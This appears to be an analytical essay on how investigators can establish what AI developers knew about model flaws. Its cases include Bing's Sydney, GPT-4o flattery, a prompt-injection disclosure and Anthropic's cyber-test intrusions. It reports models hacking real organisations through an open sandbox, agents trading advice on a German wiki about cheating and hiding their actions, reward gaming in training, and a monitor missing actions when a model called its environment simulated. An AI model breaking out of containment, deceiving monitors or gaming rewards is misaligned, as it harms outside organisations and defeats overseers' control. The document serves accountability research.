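Florida's lawyers also conflate different versions of the model in the complaint. They list Adam Raine among the people who used GPT-4o, and describe it as the model that OpenAI admitted had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission concerned the update OpenAI began releasing on April 24. According to the complaint, Adam died on the day Altman spoke at a TED conference, and a recording of that talk came out on April 15, so Adam never used that update. What OpenAI knew about the March version and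 earlier ones matters more to his family's case.

In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers use the same admission to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. But OpenAI made the admission after the rollback, so it can't show what anyone knew at launch. The lawyers also quote a May 2024 post by Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That post is about the company's priorities in general.

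Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, arguing that the risks chatbots pose to teenagers were foreseeable and that the company misled users about its safety testing, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Proving foreseeability would establish only constructive knowledge, meaning that OpenAI should have known about the risks. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

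Sworn testimony and internal documents have also come out in other cases. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Testimony under oath carries more weight than an anonymous interview, though Murati now runs a rival company. She also left OpenAI before the April 2025 update, so she can't say from experience who knew what about it.

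In September 2026, a court unsealed internal documents from OpenAI and Microsoft. Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that they included a warning about AI's effect on news publishers from the head of ChatGPT, the job held by the man who oversaw the April update. The warning's release shows that a lawsuit can make his internal messages public, though the warning itself proves nothing about flattery.

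A more relevant set of records may come from the subpoena that New York's attorney general served on June 12 for a coalition of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena covers both sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. The Slack channel and the approval record for HH would fall within those subjects.

There is better evidence of what OpenAI knew later. In August 2025 it tried to retire GPT-4o after reports of psychotic episodes among users, then restored it for paying subscribers when other users protested. It finally withdrew the model in February 2026, citing declining traffic. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. Both reasons may be genuine. Someone harmed by GPT-4o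 in January 2026 would therefore have a stronger case that OpenAI had accepted a known risk than someone harmed in the first days of the April update.

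## Finding traces of earlier knowledge outside the company

A company can ask a judge to seal its Slack messages, but it has much less control over a user's public complaint or an email that a researcher kept. Such traces can show that a developer had information about a flaw by a certain date, but they seldom show how anyone at the company interpreted it. Server logs, like those of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used, record only what a model did, so they don't show whether the developer had that information.

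### The trial of Bing's chatbot in India

In early February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. By mid-month, users were posting conversations in which it argued with and insulted them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the reply of Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

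But Microsoft had already tried an earlier version outside the lab. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) quotes a spokeswoman who said the company began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a few countries in 2021.

A limited trial is a good place to look for earlier knowledge, because ordinary users try things that testers don't and can complain in public. But a trial may not create the conditions in which a flaw appears. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, wrote on Twitter that most people exchanged only one to three messages with the chatbot, and that his team had only recently found out how it drifted in long conversations. If so, Microsoft could have learned very little about long conversations from a year of short ones.

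On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Gupta wrote that the chatbot became rude when he compared it to a robot called Sofia. When he warned that he might report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen to him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found another entry dated December 5.

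Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, took the thread to mean that Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and released it anyway. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded only that the company had been either ignorant or negligent.

Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, but the date is a good reason to believe them. Gupta posted more than two months before the launch, so he can't have been copying the later scandal. Users can sometimes edit old posts, so a copy that a web archive saved before February 2023 would be stronger evidence than the post's date. Willison (2023) reports in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the forum has since gone offline and only an archived copy of the thread remains. Anyone who finds a thread like this should save it at once.

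### Whether anyone at Microsoft read the complaint

A customer service representative did answer on the forum. She wrote, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," and asked whether it was about a Bing issue (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). So someone acting for Microsoft had read the complaint, but she didn't recognize the product and probably didn't send the complaint to the right team.

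In February, Parakhin claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. Users had posted such feedback, but it may not have reached him, in which case the thread was an unheeded signal.

Bloomberg's claim is harder to reconcile with Parakhin's. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November, which users had posted on the forum. If that is right, some engineers had specific knowledge well before the launch, whether or not they told Parakhin. But the only support Bloomberg printed was a spokesperson's statement that the earlier tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing and that the company continued to tune its techniques. A company could say that about almost any product, and the statement doesn't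 mention insults, the forum or November. Bloomberg's claim is therefore weak evidence until an engineer or a dated record supports it.

The Wall Street Journal later published a more damaging account, in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft early in 2023 that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time and more training. If they were right, someone at Microsoft knew before the launch that this model was likely to behave strangely. However, "bizarre" could describe many behaviors besides insults, and the unnamed sources may have wanted OpenAI to look like the careful partner.

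Microsoft also cannot plausibly say it had never imagined a rude chatbot. In 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for failing to realize that chatbots misbehave when provoked. Her argument establishes only that Microsoft had category knowledge.

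### Whether it was the same system

Microsoft's spokespeople described Sydney as a feature based on "earlier models", so the company could argue that Gupta had complained about a different product.

Other evidence links Sydney to the new Bing. In an Associated Press interview that a reader quoted beneath Marcus's post, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, called Sydney an early prototype of the new Bing and said there hadn't been time to erase it from the system before the launch. Fortune (2023) reports that the new chatbot also brought up a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, unprompted, in a conversation with the Associated Press.

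But two systems can share a name and run on different models. Parakhin wrote that the first version used a model called Turing-Megatron and that the launched version used the best model OpenAI had yet produced, with gradual changes in between. Neither he nor the spokespeople said which model answered Gupta. If it was an OpenAI model, the thread describes the flaw in a close predecessor. If it was the older model, the thread is closer to evidence of category knowledge, unless the rudeness came from something both versions shared, such as their hidden instructions.

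The match is also poor on frequency. Windows Central notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. A few complaints from a trial lasting a year or more are weak evidence of how often it insulted polite users.

If the reader quoted the interview accurately, Ribas openly described the Indian trial in the week of the launch. That would contradict Al-Sibai's later article, *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, which presents the trial as something Microsoft confessed to only after the scandal. However, Microsoft had not told the public about the complaints.

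### A private report of prompt injection

A private report from a researcher is usually more specific than a complaint on a forum, and the researcher can keep proof of sending it. An early example concerns prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Public demonstrations of prompt injection attracted wide attention in September 2022. Willison writes in *Notes from Bing Chat* that he coined the term on September 12. Ten days later, the AI security firm Preamble announced that it had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's first email to May 3. Preamble says that OpenAI confirmed receiving it within 30 minutes, and that Preamble sent more examples on May 4.

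Preamble had made its claim by September 23, 2022, when Jon Cefalu of Preamble linked to the announcement in a comment under a blog post by the security expert Schneier (2022). Preamble's page now carries the date March 2, 2026, which could make the claim look years newer than it is.

Both accounts come from Preamble and date from after the demonstrations, when anyone who could show they had found the flaw first stood to gain credit, so they don't show that the claim is true. Preamble reproduces its emails as pictures. The original messages with their routing data, or a statement from OpenAI, would be stronger evidence of the date.

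If Preamble's dates are right, its report about GPT-3 reached OpenAI 132 days before Willison named the flaw. A confirmation that arrives within half an hour may be automatic, and even a personal one would prove only that somebody had opened the email. Outsiders could already use the model by then, so the report can't show what OpenAI knew when it released it.

The flaw was still there in September, perhaps because prompt injection had no quick, easy fix. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* gives this explanation, which is believable partly because Preamble had reported the flaw and had little reason to excuse OpenAI if it had been neglectful.

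It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have foreseen the flaw before May. A commenter on Schneier's post wrote that engineers had known since the late 1960s that mixing instructions with data causes trouble. The commenter also quoted Schneier as saying that he had not previously considered this attack. So although the general weakness was old, its appearance in language models could still surprise an expert.

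### Replies from bug-bounty programs

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company may tell a finder that her report is a "duplicate" or describes a "known issue". That reply gives her a dated record of the company's admission that it had already heard of the flaw. "Duplicate" usually means that another outsider reported the flaw first, while "known issue" may mean that the company's own staff found it.

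Suppose a developer releases a model on May 1 and marks a finder's report as a duplicate on June 10. The original report could have arrived on May 20, so the duplicate label doesn't show that the developer knew about the behavior at launch. The finder should ask when the first report came in.

The "duplicate" label may also be wrong. Bounty programs generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a busy reviewer has an incentive to lump similar reports together. The reporting forms make this easier. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, compared with 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a security project. With so little detail, a reviewer could mark a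 flaw in a new model as a duplicate of one reported in an older model. The reply would then be evidence of what the company knew about the older model.

A rejection can also be evidence, because a finder who is told that her report is "out of scope" can prove that the company received it. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program, and it sends reports of content violations elsewhere. However, the person who read such a report may have had no reason to pass it on to anyone working on the model's behavior.

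### Hidden instructions and quick fixes

Users normally don't see a model's system prompt, but some developers publish theirs, and users sometimes get a model to repeat it. Suppose a coding assistant's prompt on launch day includes the line "Never claim that the tests passed unless you have run them." Whoever wrote that line thought the model might make false claims about tests. A specific instruction like this is better evidence of earlier knowledge than a general instruction to be accurate.

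Even so, the person who wrote the system prompt line may never have seen this model behave that way. They may have copied the line from an older model's prompt, or added it after reading about a similar incident at a competitor. If the line first appears after outsiders discover the behavior, it is probably a response to that discovery, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt after users complained of flattery.

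Prompts that users extract also need checking, because the model may leave parts out or invent others. Parakhin disputed the versions of Bing's prompt that circulated online, saying the real one would contain example conversations. A text is more likely to be genuine if several people extract the same wording in separate conversations. Whoever extracts a prompt should also record the date, since the developer can change it at any time.

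A quick fix can suggest that the developer already knew about a flaw if the fix would have taken longer to make than the time since the flaw was published. A developer can edit a prompt in an afternoon, but training and testing a new version of a model takes much longer. If a retrained model without the flaw appears two days after a researcher reports the flaw, the developer had probably started work earlier.

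The developer may have started on a fix because the researcher had reported the flaw privately under coordinated disclosure, perhaps only weeks before publishing it. An update the developer had already scheduled may have removed the flaw by accident. Or the developer may have blocked only the exact example in the researcher's post, which takes very little time. Outsiders can test for this last possibility by rewording the example and trying again.

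Microsoft responded quickly to the Bing complaints, but that isn't evidence that it had prepared the response in advance. By February 21, it had limited the length of conversations, at first to five turns, according to Windows Central. Parakhin described the limit as the fastest solution, not the best one. Engineers can impose such a limit without understanding why long conversations go wrong or having read the November forum thread.

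### A reporting system that would keep the dates

Most of these traces survive only because somebody happened to save them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a 34-author proposal that would make the evidence more dependable.

Under the proposal, a finder fills in a standard report with the system's details, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps for reproducing it and the policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the proposal also recommends including how often the bad answers appear. The finder sends the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which passes it to every company the flaw may affect. The public sees the report after a delay.

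If the center kept a log of what it sent, neither the finder nor the developer could later alter the date. A developer that called a flaw a complete surprise would have to explain why it had already received a report about it. Given the frequency figures, the developer also couldn't claim that it had heard only of a rare oddity. Because one model's flaws often appear in others, a single report sent to several rival companies could show when each was told.

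A delivery log wouldn't show that anyone had understood the report, which was the problem with Gupta's complaint. Stanford HAI describes the center as also tracking developers' efforts to fix flaws, which would help show whether they had understood a report.

A partial version of this now exists. On July 1, 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it was delivering reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues had consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but giving advice on a form doesn't commit a company to answering the reports. Finders can also download a report and send it themselves, but then FLARE-AI stores no copy and there is no independent record.

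The most promising part is a connection to VINCE, a long-established platform for reporting software vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. This arrangement comes close to the center that the researchers proposed in 2025, since an outside body would keep its own record of the flaw. However, it suits security flaws better than problems such as a chatbot being rude.

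Governments may add their own records. U.S. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer have introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain a central database of AI flaws, according to an article on traeai. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that European Union rules on reporting vulnerabilities and incidents in products were due to become binding in September 2026, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. Such deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that files a report may have to state when it found out.

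## Finding positive evidence that the developer did not know

A search that turns up no sign that a developer knew about a flaw is evidence that the developer didn't know only if the search would probably have found something had the developer known. Most of the records that could show knowledge are private, so a search of system cards, leaks and old forum threads might well find nothing either way. Finding nothing after an afternoon with the system card and a news archive is therefore very weak evidence. If a court made a company hand over every message its release team sent, and a careful reader found no mention of the flaw, that would be strong evidence that the company didn't know.

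A denial doesn't help much either, because a developer would issue one whether or not it knew. To get from "nobody has shown that they knew" to "they did not know", an investigator needs records that people who knew about the flaw would have been unlikely to produce.

### Records that fit ignorance better than knowledge

People who meet a flaw for the first time often misdiagnose it. If engineers spent two days blaming a logging error before they realized the model was at fault, they probably hadn't seen the flaw before. Similarly, when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face in July 2026, it wrote as a customer worried about its own data, which would have been strange if the staff involved had known that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. This is evidence only about the people who made contact, though. Engineers may also be surprised only by how severe a flaw is. One who writes "I didn't think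 it was this bad" already knew about the flaw.

Written predictions can also help. If a release plan forecast that a model would invent a source in one answer out of 1,000, and users then find that it does so in one out of 50, whoever wrote the forecast probably didn't know the real rate. Private forecasts are better evidence than public ones, because a company may publish reassurance it doesn't believe but has little reason to mislead its own planners. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of its biological weapons risk is a public example. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later raised that rating because of a gap in its filters that it hadn't noticed. The original rating is consistent with its writers believing that the filters covered everything.

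Companies also make expensive choices that would be odd if they had known about a flaw. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Had staff known the run would teach the model to cheat, they would have fixed the training tasks first. Anthropic also restarted the training before any outsider had complained, which matters because a company that pulls a product after a scandal may have known about the flaw for a year.

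Sometimes a company finds a flaw only when it searches logs it has had for months. This suggests that nobody had read the relevant logs, or that anyone who had didn't pass on what they saw.

### Anthropic's review of its old test runs

After OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained access to a real organization's systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest run was in April.

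Staff began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They had identified the three incidents by July 24, tried to contact the organizations on July 27, and published their account on July 30. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI's announcement had prompted the review, but it relied on Anthropic's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Several facts suggest that Anthropic did not know about the intrusions in April. It told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anyone who knew this had good reasons to close the connection, since it put other companies at risk and made the test results less reliable. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they can't have alerted Anthropic earlier. Anthropic also published its findings before any outsider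 had accused it.

Anthropic then had to correct its list. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR came across a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9. It went on to search about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The correction was embarrassing, which makes it less likely that Anthropic staged the July review to "discover" something it already knew.

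This evidence is mostly about the people who ran the search and those they reported to, so someone else may have seen part of the problem earlier. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had been aware of the misconfiguration. But it also blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic's statement would still be true if an engineer had known the most important fact, that the machines were online, but assumed that everyone wanted them to be.

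Casar (2026), a letter from U.S. Congressman Greg Casar, presses Anthropic on this. Casar had asked whether anyone at either company saw unusual activity before July 23, and whether anyone had warned Anthropic that such an incident could happen. He wrote that Anthropic's August 24 reply did not address the first question or fully answer the second. He also asked whether anyone had kept network logs and who was supposed to read them.

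METR may learn more. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR can speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its initial agreement runs for eight weeks. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

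What Anthropic knew also depends on which part of the incidents counts as the flaw. The open connection was unexamined, because sandbox mistakes are foreseeable and Anthropic concedes that more careful checks beforehand would have helped. The models' behavior was partly known, because Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of two tendencies, explaining away inconvenient evidence and continuing with a task when this could do harm. But Anthropic says its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It therefore badly underestimated how far these tendencies could go.

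### Whether monitoring should have caught the intrusions

Anthropic's review shows that the evidence was in the transcripts and that staff could find it within about a day once they looked. It can't show that they should have looked in April, because that depends on what risks people could see at the time, how much monitoring would have cost, and what other developers were doing.

Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. In August it added that its work on monitoring earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. These admissions strengthen the case that Anthropic should have known about the problem, but they are not evidence that it knew.

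Even a full review might have missed the worst incident. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the three incidents from the July review. The monitor would have flagged two of them, but it flagged only about 1% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept describing the environment as simulated in its written reasoning. When staff removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor was built on Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than one of the models involved, so the test doesn't show what the monitors available in April could have caught.

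TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* claims that automated detection has not found any breakout at either Anthropic or OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's incidents but is too strong for OpenAI, where a monitoring tool flagged the agents' message board on June 27 and another alert led staff to the agents on July 19.

### Looking for flaws that nobody has listed

Anthropic's staff knew what they were searching for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for flaws nobody has thought to test for. The idea is that when a model fails people, their reactions often reveal it, even if they don't realize what went wrong.

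OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. A reasoning model, which Sheahan calls a judge, picks out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Without starting from a list of flaws, it checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quotes its evidence. Models then sort the problems into common themes.

In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT didn't check which the user meant and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing everything. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish some work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

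Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. As a check, the judges compared three models using only conversation text. They found that GPT-5 had a less casual tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, as OpenAI and its users already believed.

OpenAI also tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-team attempts in which problems were more common than usual, and compared their severity scores, from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which did better than the still older o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, hadn't been capable enough for this work. A critic who thinks OpenAI should have used this method at the start of 2025 would have to account for that result.

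The results show that the judges notice real problems, but not that OpenAI discovered a flaw it didn't already know about. Most of the published examples break rules that OpenAI had already written. Sheahan also doesn't give the underlying rates, so "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Because the search begins with unhappy users, it would tend to miss flaws that people enjoy, such as the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which many users rated well.

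If a developer runs such a search regularly and keeps the dated results, those results are useful evidence. If users plainly hate some behavior but it doesn't appear in six months of results, the developer probably hadn't noticed it. If it does appear, the investigator still has to find out who read the results.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Some flaws first appear when a company's own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group access and monitored the model. OpenAI then saw "novel failures" that its pre-release evaluations had missed, including attempts to get around restrictions, and paused access.

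OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

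The pause is good evidence that the specific failures surprised OpenAI, because it interrupted work on a valuable model without outside pressure. Earlier models had also usually stopped and gone back to the user when they hit a restriction, which gave OpenAI reason to expect the same from this one. But OpenAI had limited and monitored access from the start, so it must have thought something might go wrong.

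The failures were "novel" only until somebody saw them. OpenAI didn't date the pause, but it wrote on July 20 that it had begun restoring access several weeks earlier, so some of its staff had seen a model work around its restrictions before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The same document is evidence that OpenAI didn't know about the failures when internal use began, and that some staff knew by July. How far this applies to the breach depends on whether those staff told the people running the hacking tests, and on how closely the models were related.

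### When not knowing is useful

Companies can also benefit from ignorance. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that it can help institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her main example is the Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. McGoey suggests that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to know the least about a drug's safety and efficacy.

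FDA reviewers had raised concerns about the drug Ketek in 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. The agency's managers nevertheless kept citing a fraudulent study to defend the drug after dozens of patients had developed liver problems or died.

In an interview with New Humanist, McGoey defines strategic ignorance as the ability to use whatever is unknown in a situation to win or keep power. This is too broad for judging a developer's state of mind, because it covers a company that honestly missed a flaw and later pleads ignorance in court, even though the company didn't arrange to be ignorant. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes a passage from her earlier work that includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information". That is closer to what critics usually mean when they say a developer didn't want to know, and to willful blindness in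 law.

Many gaps in knowledge also fall between innocent and deliberate. Fernández Pinto describes the historian Robert Proctor's view that ignorance can be a gap nobody has filled yet, a by-product of choices about what to study, or something people create on purpose. Many gaps in AI testing are probably by-products, because teams test for the flaws they have datasets for without deciding to neglect the rest.

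Deliberate ignorance can look like office routine. *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge*, a study of HIV clinics, describes how people keep awkward facts from having any effect by burying them in paperwork or by using the division of labor as an excuse to keep related facts apart. An AI company could do the same by putting a bad result in an appendix, or by making sure the people who read red-team tickets never meet the people who approve releases. But many companies are organized like that for ordinary reasons, so an organization chart alone doesn't prove that ignorance was deliberate.

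### Why a test didn't happen

The best evidence that a developer deliberately avoided learning about a behavior is usually the history of a test it could have run. An investigator should look for the earliest mention of the test, then trace what people did with the idea.

| What to check | Nobody thought of the test | Staff dropped it for time or money | Someone avoided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
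| Earliest mention | After the outside discovery | Before release, in a plan or budget | Before release, perhaps next to a guess that the result would be bad |
| Reason given at the time | None, because nobody made a decision | Cost, staffing or a deadline | The trouble a bad result would cause, or a vague reason that keeps changing |
| Other tests in the same period | They went ahead as planned | Staff also dropped tests likely to produce good news | Equally expensive tests with safer answers went ahead |
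| What happened next | Staff added the test once they learned of the flaw | Someone set a new date or added a safeguard | The date kept slipping, or someone removed the worrying part of the test |

Comparison with other tests is often the most revealing, because a deadline should affect all of them. If a company ran four tests of how likeable its model is but didn't run a two-hour test of whether it lies, the deadline is a weak explanation for the missing test.

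Postponed tests are the hardest to judge. OpenAI had started work on a sycophancy test before the April 2025 update, so somebody had thought of it. The project's tickets might show whether the staff ran out of time or someone told them to stop. Similarly, Anthropic said it "had never tested" the kind of exercise that led to its incidents, but we can't tell from that whether anyone had suggested testing it.

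Anthropic has been more open about a safeguard it removed. It says it trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One included early versions of training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, and the other left them out and also changed some rewards. Staff weren't sure the tasks were any good and had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

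Anthropic tested both versions before it chose, so this doesn't look like avoidance. It knew about a small decline, accepted it, and was too optimistic about what the decline meant. The original test results would show whether the decline looked as small at the time as Anthropic now describes it.

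## Telling accepted risk from silence

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is easy to classify because the company described both versions and explained why it chose one. More often, an investigator can prove that a developer knew about a flaw but not what it decided to do about it. The developer may have weighed the flaw and gone ahead, or nobody may have decided anything. In either case, the company may also have separately chosen not to disclose the flaw.

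### What each choice leaves behind

Suppose that in 40 of 10,000 trial conversations, a coding assistant falsely reports that tests passed. Three days before launch, the head of product writes: "I accept false test reports in up to 0.5% of conversations, because users can rerun the tests. We will show the raw test output next to the model's summary. If the rate rises above 1%, we will withdraw the model."

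This is a considered acceptance. The date shows that she made the decision before anyone knew how it would turn out, and her name shows that someone with authority made it. An investigator can check her reason against the test results, and whether the company showed the raw output. The 1% limit is the most convincing part, because it commits her to the expensive step of taking the assistant off sale. If the rate reaches 1.4% in the second week and the assistant stays on sale, the company has broken its own rule.

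Real records are rarely this clear. A short message thread can contain a serious decision, and someone may have rushed through a completed risk form just before launch. If there is no sign of a decision, "accepted" is probably the wrong label, and the investigator should ask who could have decided and whether they knew.

Different evidence points to silence. The developer may fail to tell the people affected while they can still protect themselves. It may describe a type of behavior only in general terms when it has a record of a specific event, or disclose the event only after a reporter calls. None of these proves that anyone meant to hide anything. A company that publishes the day after a reporter's call may have been planning to publish anyway. If so, it should be able to produce a draft from before the call.

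### The alert that didn't work on Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert is a useful comparison because Congress obtained many of the internal records. The "AOA disagree" alert tells pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, give different readings. Boeing meant it to be standard on every 737 MAX. In August 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, the company learned that the alert worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display. More than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020.

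Boeing said in a May 2019 statement that it had reviewed the problem in 2017, concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and left the repair for a later software update. The committee found that Boeing had planned this update for 2020. The dated review, the reason and the plan together look like a considered acceptance. But Boeing also said that its senior leaders were not involved in the review. They learned of the problem only after a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Staff who could postpone a repair had therefore accepted the fault without the executives' knowledge.

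Boeing did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the fault until after the crash, and it kept delivering planes that had it. A pilot who saw no alert could reasonably have thought the sensors agreed. The 2017 review may explain why Boeing delayed the repair, but it doesn't explain why Boeing didn't write to its customers about the fault.

When the FAA learned of the fault, it rated the risk as low, as Boeing had, though it added that telling airlines earlier would have reduced confusion. Indonesian investigators nevertheless listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash. The plane had flown with a faulty sensor the day before, and without an alert, that crew had nothing to write down that might have led mechanics to the sensor. This is a good argument against letting a company's severity rating decide whether it discloses a flaw,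 since outsiders may need the information for something the company never considered.

The comparison is limited because the alert either worked on a given plane or didn't, while most flaws in AI models appear only some of the time. The committee also had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and no outsider has comparable records for the cases below.

### When a delay is legitimate

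A developer can have a good reason to keep a flaw from the public for a while, because attackers can use a security hole that is published before it is repaired. When OpenAI finds holes in other organizations' software, its policy favors contacting the owner's security team privately and avoiding public trackers by default. A program manager keeps records of each report, so OpenAI should be able to show when it found a hole and when it told the owner.

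The danger of attackers doesn't justify keeping a security hole from its owner, who can't start repairing it until someone explains the problem. Suppose a developer confirms a hole on day 10, tells the owner on day 11, waits until the owner has repaired it on day 40, and publishes on day 45. That is slow but defensible. If the developer first tells the owner on day 40, the hole stays open a month longer than necessary.

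Developers also delay disclosure because they haven't finished investigating, or because lawyers or the affected organization have asked them to wait. An unfinished investigation is a poor reason to say nothing, though it is a good reason to leave out details. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 rules allow it to publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete.

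### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. They exchanged advice on cheating at their tasks and hiding what they did. A moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the activity ended suddenly. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the traces while searching the internet for unauthorized agents.

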